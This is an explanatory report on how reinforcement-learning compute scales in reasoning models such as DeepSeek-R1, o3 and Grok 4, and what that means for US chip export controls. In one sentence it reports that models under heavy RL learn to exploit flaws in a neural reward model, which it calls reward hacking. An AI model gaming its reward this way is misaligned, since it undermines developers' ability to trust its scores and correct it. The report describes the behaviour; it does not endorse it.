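# Returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models, and what they mean for chip export controls

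## How reasoning models are trained and what chip export controls restrict

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI released an early one in September 2024, and since then developers have improved such models in large part through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips. The United States has restricted the sale of the best of these chips to China since October 2022. How much the restrictions hold back Chinese developers depends partly on how much a model improves when its developer uses more compute for RL.

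### Counting compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers estimate the compute used in ordinary training with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (see, for example, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are used to run the model over the text and four to calculate how to change the parameter.

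DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, illustrates the rule. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a design called "mixture of experts"), so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A slightly different calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴, which is as close as such estimates usually get.

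People who pay for chips tend to count in GPU-hours instead. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 H800 chips from the American firm Nvidia. Dividing the total operations in pretraining by the total GPU-hours gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second from each chip. A faster chip does more operations in an hour, so comparing two figures in GPU-hours requires knowing which chips were used.

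Researchers usually discuss compute in multiples of ten, partly because training runs vary so much in size. Those in a table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) range from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of nearly a million. The other reason is that returns tend to depend on the factor by which compute grows, not the amount added. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports a pattern of this kind for model size. The models' prediction error (the "loss") fell with size as a power law with exponent −0.13, so a tenfold larger model had about 26% less loss, and another tenfold increase removed 26% of what was left. Loss falls similarly smoothly with compute. Each further fixed amount of compute reduces loss by less, while each tenfold increase still brings a comparable improvement, so researchers plot compute on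 a logarithmic scale.

Even in pretraining, a model's performance depends on how its developers use compute as well as on the total amount. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about the same compute because its developers trained it on four times as much text.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

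Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on web pages and e-books. The result, called a base model, contains a lot of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good response, and the model learns to answer in that style. This method is limited for teaching reasoning because the model imitates the examples, and written solutions often leave out the false starts and the checking.

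RL comes after that. When it is used to train reasoning, it is important to have a verifiable reward, which is a score that a program can compute without human judgement. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a known one, and for coding, it runs the model's code against tests.

Developers vary the order of training stages. As DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained one model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the V3 base. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. R1-Zero solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, ran RL, and then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces (the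 text a model writes while working through a problem), which DeepSeek generated with the model from the first RL stage and filtered for correct answers. A second round of RL covered general helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

### One problem through the training loop

The last step of one problem in DeepSeek's training examples is to find the positive integer n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The answer is 12, since 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145².

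The model receives the problem and writes sixteen attempts, or rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. One rollout might factor the equation, another might try small numbers, and a third might make an arithmetic mistake. Suppose five rollouts reach the correct answer, 12. The checking program gives those five a reward of 1 and the other eleven a reward of 0.

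The average reward is 5/16, or about 0.31. Subtracting this from each reward gives each of the five correct rollouts an "advantage" of +0.69 and each of the eleven wrong ones an advantage of −0.31. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, also rescales the advantages. The training software then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of every token in all sixteen rollouts, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A cap on the size of the change limits how far any one batch can move the model. The adjusted model then attempts new problems.

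If all sixteen rollouts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training, although generating the attempts took just as much compute. The reward also applies to the whole rollout, so an attempt that reaches 12 by a lucky guess gets the same credit as one that derives it correctly. The method relies on sound reasoning reaching right answers more often than luck does, over a very large number of attempts.

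DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million rollouts. It ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 problems and sixteen rollouts per problem. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became several times more frequent, though DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a required layout.

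RL compute covers both generating rollouts and updating the model. These tasks differ enough that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran them on separate sets of GPUs, with some generating text continuously and the rest updating the model.

The loop works only where answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's RL data because it could not easily determine whether they were correct. It also chose not to use a second neural network to score answers to the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models under heavy RL learn to exploit flaws in the scoring network, which developers call reward hacking.

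### One attempt or many: pass@1 and pass@k

The sixteen rollouts also illustrate the two scores reported in most RL research. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, here 5/16 or 31%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The sixteen rollouts can form 1,820 different groups of four, and 330 of those contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 330/1,820, or 82%. Chen and colleagues introduced this method because the obvious shortcut, subtracting the fourth power of the failure rate from 1, gives a biased estimate (here 78%).

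The gap between the scores can be wide. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But a model can achieve its pass@k score in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among a hundred attempts, but only 44.5% when the attempt chosen was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Where no checker is available, a common substitute is consensus, a majority vote over the final answers.

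Pass@1 and pass@k can also move separately. If training makes a model repeat its most reliable approach, pass@1 goes up, but pass@100 may hardly change.

### What o1 and R1 introduced

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. The announcement reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Using the consensus of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Its charts show o1's accuracy rising with more RL and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm or the amounts of compute it used, and it hid the raw reasoning traces from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons.

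DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It scored 79.8% on the same exam, slightly above the 79.2% scored by a December version of o1. Unlike OpenAI with o1, DeepSeek described its training method, let anyone download the model, and released several smaller models trained on R1's output. Outside researchers could now study RL for reasoning on a strong model, and could copy and criticise DeepSeek's method. Much of the public evidence on returns to RL compute came after that release.

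### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer runs pretraining and RL once, however many people later use the model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the length of the reasoning trace.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so a model of DeepSeek-V3's size needs roughly 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A reasoning trace of 15,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, thirty times as much as a 500-token answer, and more in practice because long texts add overhead. Around three billion such traces would use as much compute as V3's pretraining, and a popular service could plausibly generate that many.

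In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord stressed that a company can spread a training cost over more customers, but not a cost that recurs with every answer. This distinction also complicates claims about what RL achieves, because RL both improves a model and lengthens its answers. A higher score after RL may therefore partly reflect extra compute that someone has to pay for with every question.

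### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced restrictions on China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained its models on the H800. The Bureau restricted these versions too in 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. In 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in 2025 the second Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing scheme that its predecessor had issued in January,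 began requiring licences for the H20, and in August approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review, and the president imposed an accompanying 25% tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A rule of November 2026 covers data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-run aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and deploy frontier models, which covers both training and inference.

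These controls affect a model only indirectly, by removing some of the compute its developer would otherwise have had ("denied compute"). The damage depends on how much that compute would have improved the model. If a developer has a tenth of the RL compute it wanted, and a tenfold increase typically adds 20 points on some test, it falls 20 points behind. If the increase adds only 3 points, a modest improvement in method might make up the difference. A chip shortage may also limit how many users can get long answers. A developer may find ways around the shortage, such as using algorithms that need less compute or training on a stronger model's reasoning traces. It is disputed whether, given all this, denying a rival compute matters more or less than it did when pretraining drove most of the progress.

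## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Estimates of RL compute range from less than 1% of a model's pretraining compute to about as much as pretraining. The lowest and highest estimates are not strictly comparable, because developers count different things. For some of the best-known models, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, the public evidence is a chart or a multiple that doesn't give an absolute amount of compute.

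### What the figures count

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counts running whatever model scores the attempts as a third component of RL compute, alongside rollouts and updates. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem takes almost no compute, as *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out, but a second language model acting as grader uses compute on every rollout. Coding agents add further overhead, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), because the developer has to set up and run an environment (the codebase and tools the model works with) for each attempt. Building the environments also costs money, which GPU-hours don't measure. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following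 year.

The split between generation and updates also depends heavily on the unit. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter and generating it takes two, so updates should make up three-quarters of the operations. But generation takes most of the chip time and energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used in the last stages of training. The GPUs doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts that averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generation is slow because a model produces its tokens one after another, and the chip spends much of that time fetching data from memory instead of calculating.

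Reinforcement learning's share of pretraining compute can therefore be several times larger in GPU-hours than in operations. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts also averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and training on them would have taken about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In GPU-hours, R1-Zero's share was nearly 4%.

Most published figures also cover only the final run and leave out failed runs and experiments. For Olmo 3, these took 82% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that the institute used for training and development. The fraction was 68.5% in pretraining and 91–93% in RL, so for each GPU-hour in a final RL run, the institute used another ten to thirteen on development, compared with about two in pretraining. Counting only final runs therefore understates RL's share of compute. Post-training (everything after the shared base model, including RL) took 8% of the GPU-hours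 in Olmo 3's final runs, but RL alone took about 17% once Morrison and colleagues included development.

Commercial developers also spend most of their R&D compute outside final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings revealed their spending. These ratios combine pretraining and RL, so they do not give RL's share. A company that learns from others what works could in theory skip many experiments, but Denain and Wu thought three uncertain ratios were too little evidence to tell whether this happens.

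### What DeepSeek and other open developers have disclosed

The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 H800 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero's run equals 3.8% of the 2.664 million GPU-hours used to pretrain V3, and the total equals 5.5%. (Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero because they rounded its GPU-hours to 100,000.) The table excludes V3's training and some preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

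Before DeepSeek published those numbers, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, had made an estimate several times higher. Its article *How far can reasoning models scale* put R1's RL at about $1 million, 6 × 10²³ FLOP (20% of pretraining compute) and 2 trillion generated tokens. But even if every rollout of R1-Zero, the larger of the two runs, had reached the later limit of 65,536 tokens, DeepSeek would have generated only 0.35 trillion tokens. Estimates for models whose developers disclosed less could easily be wrong by as much.

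In December 2025, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. This budget covers all post-training, including more than one round of RL. DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in six domains, used those models to write training data for the final model, and then ran RL on the final model as well. If "pretraining cost" means the cost of V3's original run, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times the R1 total. That would be modest growth for eleven months, although the actual budget could have been larger.

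RL compute can also grow while its share stays constant, because pretraining runs get bigger. DeepSeek pretrained its largest 2026 model, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. That took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's pretraining, so RL compute would also have had to triple to keep the same share.

Even a large RL run can be a small fraction of pretraining compute when the base model is very large. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100-hours for RL, close to DeepSeek's total for R1. But Nvidia started from a Llama model that Meta had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI put the RL stage at under 1% of pretraining compute. For Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning, it was under 0.01%. Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning traces from other companies' models, so these low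 figures are weak evidence of how much RL a developer needs when there is no stronger model to learn from.

### What outsiders infer about o3, Grok 4 and Composer

The claim that OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 rests on a chart in the o3 launch video, which plots AIME scores against training compute. The presenters did not say which compute they meant. Epoch AI inferred that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that figure had included pretraining, the model would probably have failed almost every problem. The inference seems sound, but it gives only the ratio between the two models' RL compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, adds that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, RL compute also rose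 about tenfold relative to pretraining compute between o1 and o3.

xAI went further with Grok 4 in July 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times as much compute as before. A chart at the launch drew Grok 4's RL compute about as large as its pretraining compute. xAI attached no absolute amounts, and "pretraining scale" could refer to operations, GPU-hours or simply the number of chips.

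R&D World quoted xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying at the launch that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. The increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4 is hard to reconcile with the other launch statements unless it refers to RL alone. If the two models had similar pretraining, and RL compute rose from a tenth of the pretraining compute to an equal amount, then total compute less than doubled. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took the claim in the narrower sense, reporting that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3.

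The highest ratio comes from Cursor, an American coding-tool company that built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much compute as the base model. However, Cursor describes this training as continued pretraining followed by RL, and the executive's figure does not separate the two.

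### Growing from a low base

Suppose RL costs a share *s* of pretraining. In units of the pretraining cost, total training cost is 1 + *s*. Raising RL tenfold brings it to 1 + 10*s*, so the total grows by a factor of

(1 + 10*s*) / (1 + *s*).

This is 1.09 when *s* is 0.01, 1.8 when *s* is 0.1, and 5.5 when *s* is 1. So a developer whose RL compute starts at 1% of its pretraining compute can increase RL a hundredfold and only double its total training compute. The next tenfold increase adds nine times the pretraining compute. The table applies the formula to the figures above.

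| Model | Share *s* | Basis | Growth in total cost if *s* rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 0.4% | Inferred from Nvidia's GPU-hours, in operations | 1.03 |
| R1-Zero | 3.8% | Disclosed GPU-hours | 1.3 |
| R1, including R1-Zero | 5.5% | Disclosed GPU-hours | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 8.6% | Disclosed GPU-hours; mostly RL | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% | Disclosed share; all post-training | over 1.8 |
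| Grok 4 | about 100% | Inferred from a chart and a phrase | 5.5 |
| Composer 2 | up to 300% | Executive's statement; includes continued pretraining | up to 7.8 |

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The first few tenfold increases in spending were a one-off opportunity, open even to developers with few chips.

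The formula leaves out the compute used for experiments. If a developer needs far more experiments for RL than for pretraining, as the Allen Institute did, RL's effective share of compute is higher, and RL can grow for less time before it adds substantially to the total.

### Has the growth of RL slowed?

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the rapid growth in RL compute would soon end. OpenAI had announced o3 months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months from roughly R1's level, it would match the largest training runs, over 10²⁶ FLOP, by about 2026. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

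Overestimating R1's cost changes this forecast only a little, because growth was so fast. At tenfold growth every four months, starting from $294,000 instead of $1 million delays the crossing by about two months. The error may be larger when measured in operations, and the delay would then be perhaps six months.

With Grok 4, xAI seems to have reached the point where RL compute matches pretraining compute early, in mid-2025. DeepSeek was apparently still far from it that December. Cursor's plans fit the forecast. It built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base as Composer 2, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. That requires compute for a new pretraining run as well as for more RL.

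A developer that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining needs 5.5 times its total training compute to increase RL compute another tenfold. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though these totals include serving customers as well as training. If training compute grows in line with spending, the tenfold increase would take about 15 months at Anthropic's rate and 19 months at OpenAI's, compared with the three to five months that Epoch AI assumed for the early phase.

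A company can get around the limit for a while by moving chips from experiments to final runs, which take a small part of research compute, or by cutting pretraining. It can also get more out of the same chips. xAI said new infrastructure and algorithms increased the compute efficiency of Grok 4's training sixfold, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. The forecast's reasoning looks right for developers at or near parity, but the slowdown is inferred from budgets, and none of the figures here tracks one leading developer's RL compute from mid-2025 into 2026.

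Developers whose post-training compute is well below parity with pretraining can still scale it up with relatively little additional compute, if they can get the chips. DeepSeek-V3.2's stated minimum for post-training is 10% of pretraining compute, again measured against V3's pretraining. Increasing that minimum tenfold would have needed about 2.4 million more H800 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on V3's 2,048-chip cluster, excluding experiments.

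## The slope and the ceiling of reinforcement-learning gains

"Returns" to RL compute can mean either the slope or the ceiling. The slope is the gain in score from a tenfold increase in compute, starting from the developer's current level. The ceiling is the score a training recipe would approach if its compute grew without limit. A developer on a steep part of the curve can get a better model by buying more chips, but one near its ceiling has to change the algorithm, the training problems or the base model.

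### The sigmoid curve

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, fitted their results with a formula that contains both:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the model's score after an amount *C* of RL compute, *R*₀ is its score before RL, and *A* is the ceiling, so RL can add at most *A* − *R*₀. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and *B* sets how sharply the score rises. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. The curve is steep around *C*mid and flat at both ends.

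Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model starts at 25%, its ceiling is 61%, *B* is 1 and *C*mid is 3,000 GPU-hours. After 3,000 GPU-hours it has made half of its possible 36-point gain and scores 43%. After 30,000 GPU-hours the denominator is 1.1, so the score is 25 + 36/1.1, or 57.7%, which is about 15 points higher. After 300,000 GPU-hours the score is 60.6%, a further gain of only about 3 points, and another tenfold increase would add about 0.3.

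Losing nine-tenths of its compute would therefore lower this developer's score by 15 points if it had planned to use 30,000 hours, but by only 3 points if it had planned to use 300,000.

The curves that Khatri and colleagues measured flatten even faster. Well past *C*mid, each tenfold increase in compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 10 to the power *B*. For their standard run *B* was 1.92, so the distance shrinks by a factor of about 80. With that value in the example, the first tenfold increase would add 17.6 points and the second 0.4.

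### The ScaleRL experiments

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, which are much faster than the H800s DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters that the team had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The team took about 53,000 maths problems, held back 1,000 for testing and trained the model on the rest. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem sixteen times, and the score was the average pass rate. The team usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curve, because scores rose very quickly at first and only later followed it.

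The researchers first compared design choices one at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained with it for much longer. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely matched the second half. The fitted ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual scores levelled off near 65%. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the scores up to 45,000.

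The team predicted the second half of a very long run, but little gain was left to predict. By the fitted parameters, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. If it started at around 25%, the second half added only about two points, roughly the team's margin of error for the ceiling, which they estimated from three runs of the same recipe.

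Comparing the sigmoid with another formula gives better evidence for it. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same first half of the run. The power law gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when they left out the first 5,000 hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. If the sigmoid is right, increasing compute from 100,000 to a million GPU-hours would add only about one percentage point.

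### What raised the ceiling

The table gives the fitted values for four of the longer runs.

| Run | *C*mid (GPU-hours) | *B* | Ceiling *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

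Model size made the largest difference here. Scout, the larger model, also passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. Other researchers have used a joint formula to study how the ceiling depends on pretraining more generally.

Longer rollouts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled *C*mid, so these runs trailed the standard run at first and overtook it later. A developer with only a few thousand GPU-hours would do better with the standard settings, despite their lower ceiling. A compute shortage can therefore affect which recipe a developer chooses as well as how far it gets with it.

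In the early comparisons, two technical choices also raised the ceiling substantially. The first was the loss type, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, had much higher ceilings than the widely used DAPO. The second was numerical precision. The GPUs that generate rollouts and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

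Other choices mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. These included how to average the training signal across rollouts, how to rescale the advantages and how to order the problems. Generating rollouts continuously also helped mainly by saving time.

However, whether a choice affects the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues also started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Nearly all of these versions had about the same ceiling, including those with DAPO or lower precision. The DAPO version was only somewhat slower (*B* was 1.77 instead of 2.01). The nine-point gain from better precision came from fixing a weakness that the full recipe mostly avoids even without the fix, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model. In Scout, the fix still helped.

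Some recipes broke down before they got near any ceiling. The team's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so running it for longer would have wasted compute.

### What the ceiling applies to

The formula assumes a fixed base model and a fixed set of training problems. A longer run repeats the same problems more times, so the ceiling is what this model can learn from these problems with this recipe. A developer that keeps adding new and harder problems might not see progress level off in the same way.

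The experiments mostly used maths problems. One run mixed maths with coding, and the curve fitted both subjects, with ceilings of 59.5% and 61.5%. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes scores easier to predict but may hide weaknesses elsewhere. In runs with small batches, scores on these test problems kept rising after scores on outside tests had stalled.

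The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *How to scale RL* (2025), noted that the study didn't test how the results depend on the training data or base model. It also argued that accuracy on RL problems is much more bounded than the prediction error used in pretraining, so the curves are most useful for comparing recipes. That seems right. The study is good evidence that gains from a fixed recipe level off, but weak evidence about how far RL as a whole can go.

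### A formula with no ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted their results with a formula that has no ceiling below 100%. They used GRPO to train 63 models on more than 50,000 maths problems. Most came from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their measure was the error rate *L*, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and they found that

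log *L* = −*k*(*N*) log *C* + *E*(*N*),

where *N* is again the number of parameters and *E*(*N*) is a constant for each model size. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. The fraction depends on *k*, which grows with model size but levels off:

*k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*).

For the base models, one of their fits gives *K*max = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 13.1 billion. With these values, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 10% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model, 20% for 32 billion parameters and 23% for 72 billion. The limit for an infinitely large model is 27%. With small amounts of compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could train for more steps on the same compute.

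Tan and colleagues reported that the formula fitted very well (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). It also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though with lower values of *k*. Training on maths improved scores on other maths tests but barely changed scores in coding and science. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

An appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper suggests that these results don't contradict ScaleRL. They fitted a second formula, an S-shaped curve in which errors level off above zero, and it also matched their data closely. Their runs don't show which formula would hold with much more compute.

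### Telling a straight line from a sigmoid

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, once on maths alone and once on maths with some coding. They then fitted its scores on five tests with both the sigmoid and a log-linear curve, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over those 200 steps the curves were often almost indistinguishable, and both had an average R² above 0.99. This is expected, because any short stretch of a sigmoid is close to a straight line.

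They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The run with coding levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted most of its later scores better. Predictions were fairly reliable for maths tests but less so for coding and planning. A different mix of problems changed which curve predicted better, even with the same base model and almost the same method.

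The table shows their fits for the run with coding. (Cheng and colleagues gave the slopes per unit of natural logarithm, converted here to a tenfold increase.)

| Test | Points added by a tenfold increase | Ceiling, fitted against GPU-hours | Ceiling, fitted against training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 7.0 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 21.9 | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 10.9 | 35.8% | 36.2% |
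| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 4.5 | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 12.9 | 76.2% | 74.0% |

For the same run and scores, the fitted LiveCodeBench ceiling differs by more than ten points depending on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or steps. In the maths-only run, the fitted LiveCodeBench ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng and colleagues warned that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings". *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports the same difficulty. Its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so its fits use a local slope instead.

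The ceilings also apply only to one model and one training recipe. This run's fitted ceiling on AIME 2024 was about 46%, while DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the same exam.

An estimated slope is fairly reliable near the amount of compute where researchers measured it. Estimating a ceiling requires a run long enough to show gains flattening, which few researchers outside the large companies can afford. Steady log-linear gains in a short study don't rule out a ceiling, and any ceiling such a study reports may only be extrapolated from a slight bend in the curve.

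### Evidence from games

Researchers can test RL over a wide range of compute more cheaply with games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind by training small neural networks, rather than language models, from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax.

They scored the networks with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Two trained networks played the same 1,024 game levels separately, the higher score won each level, and the win rates determined the ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. A 241-point lead means winning about 80% of the time.

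Zheng and colleagues fitted these lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. The predictions for 10¹⁸ were off by about 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 10¹⁹, scores in both games were about 80 points below the predictions. Among Craftax networks of the size the team's formula recommended for each budget, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 123 points, roughly half the fitted slope. This could be the start of a plateau, although one shortfall is weak evidence. The largest Craftax run still scored 54.0%, compared with a previous best of 20.6%.

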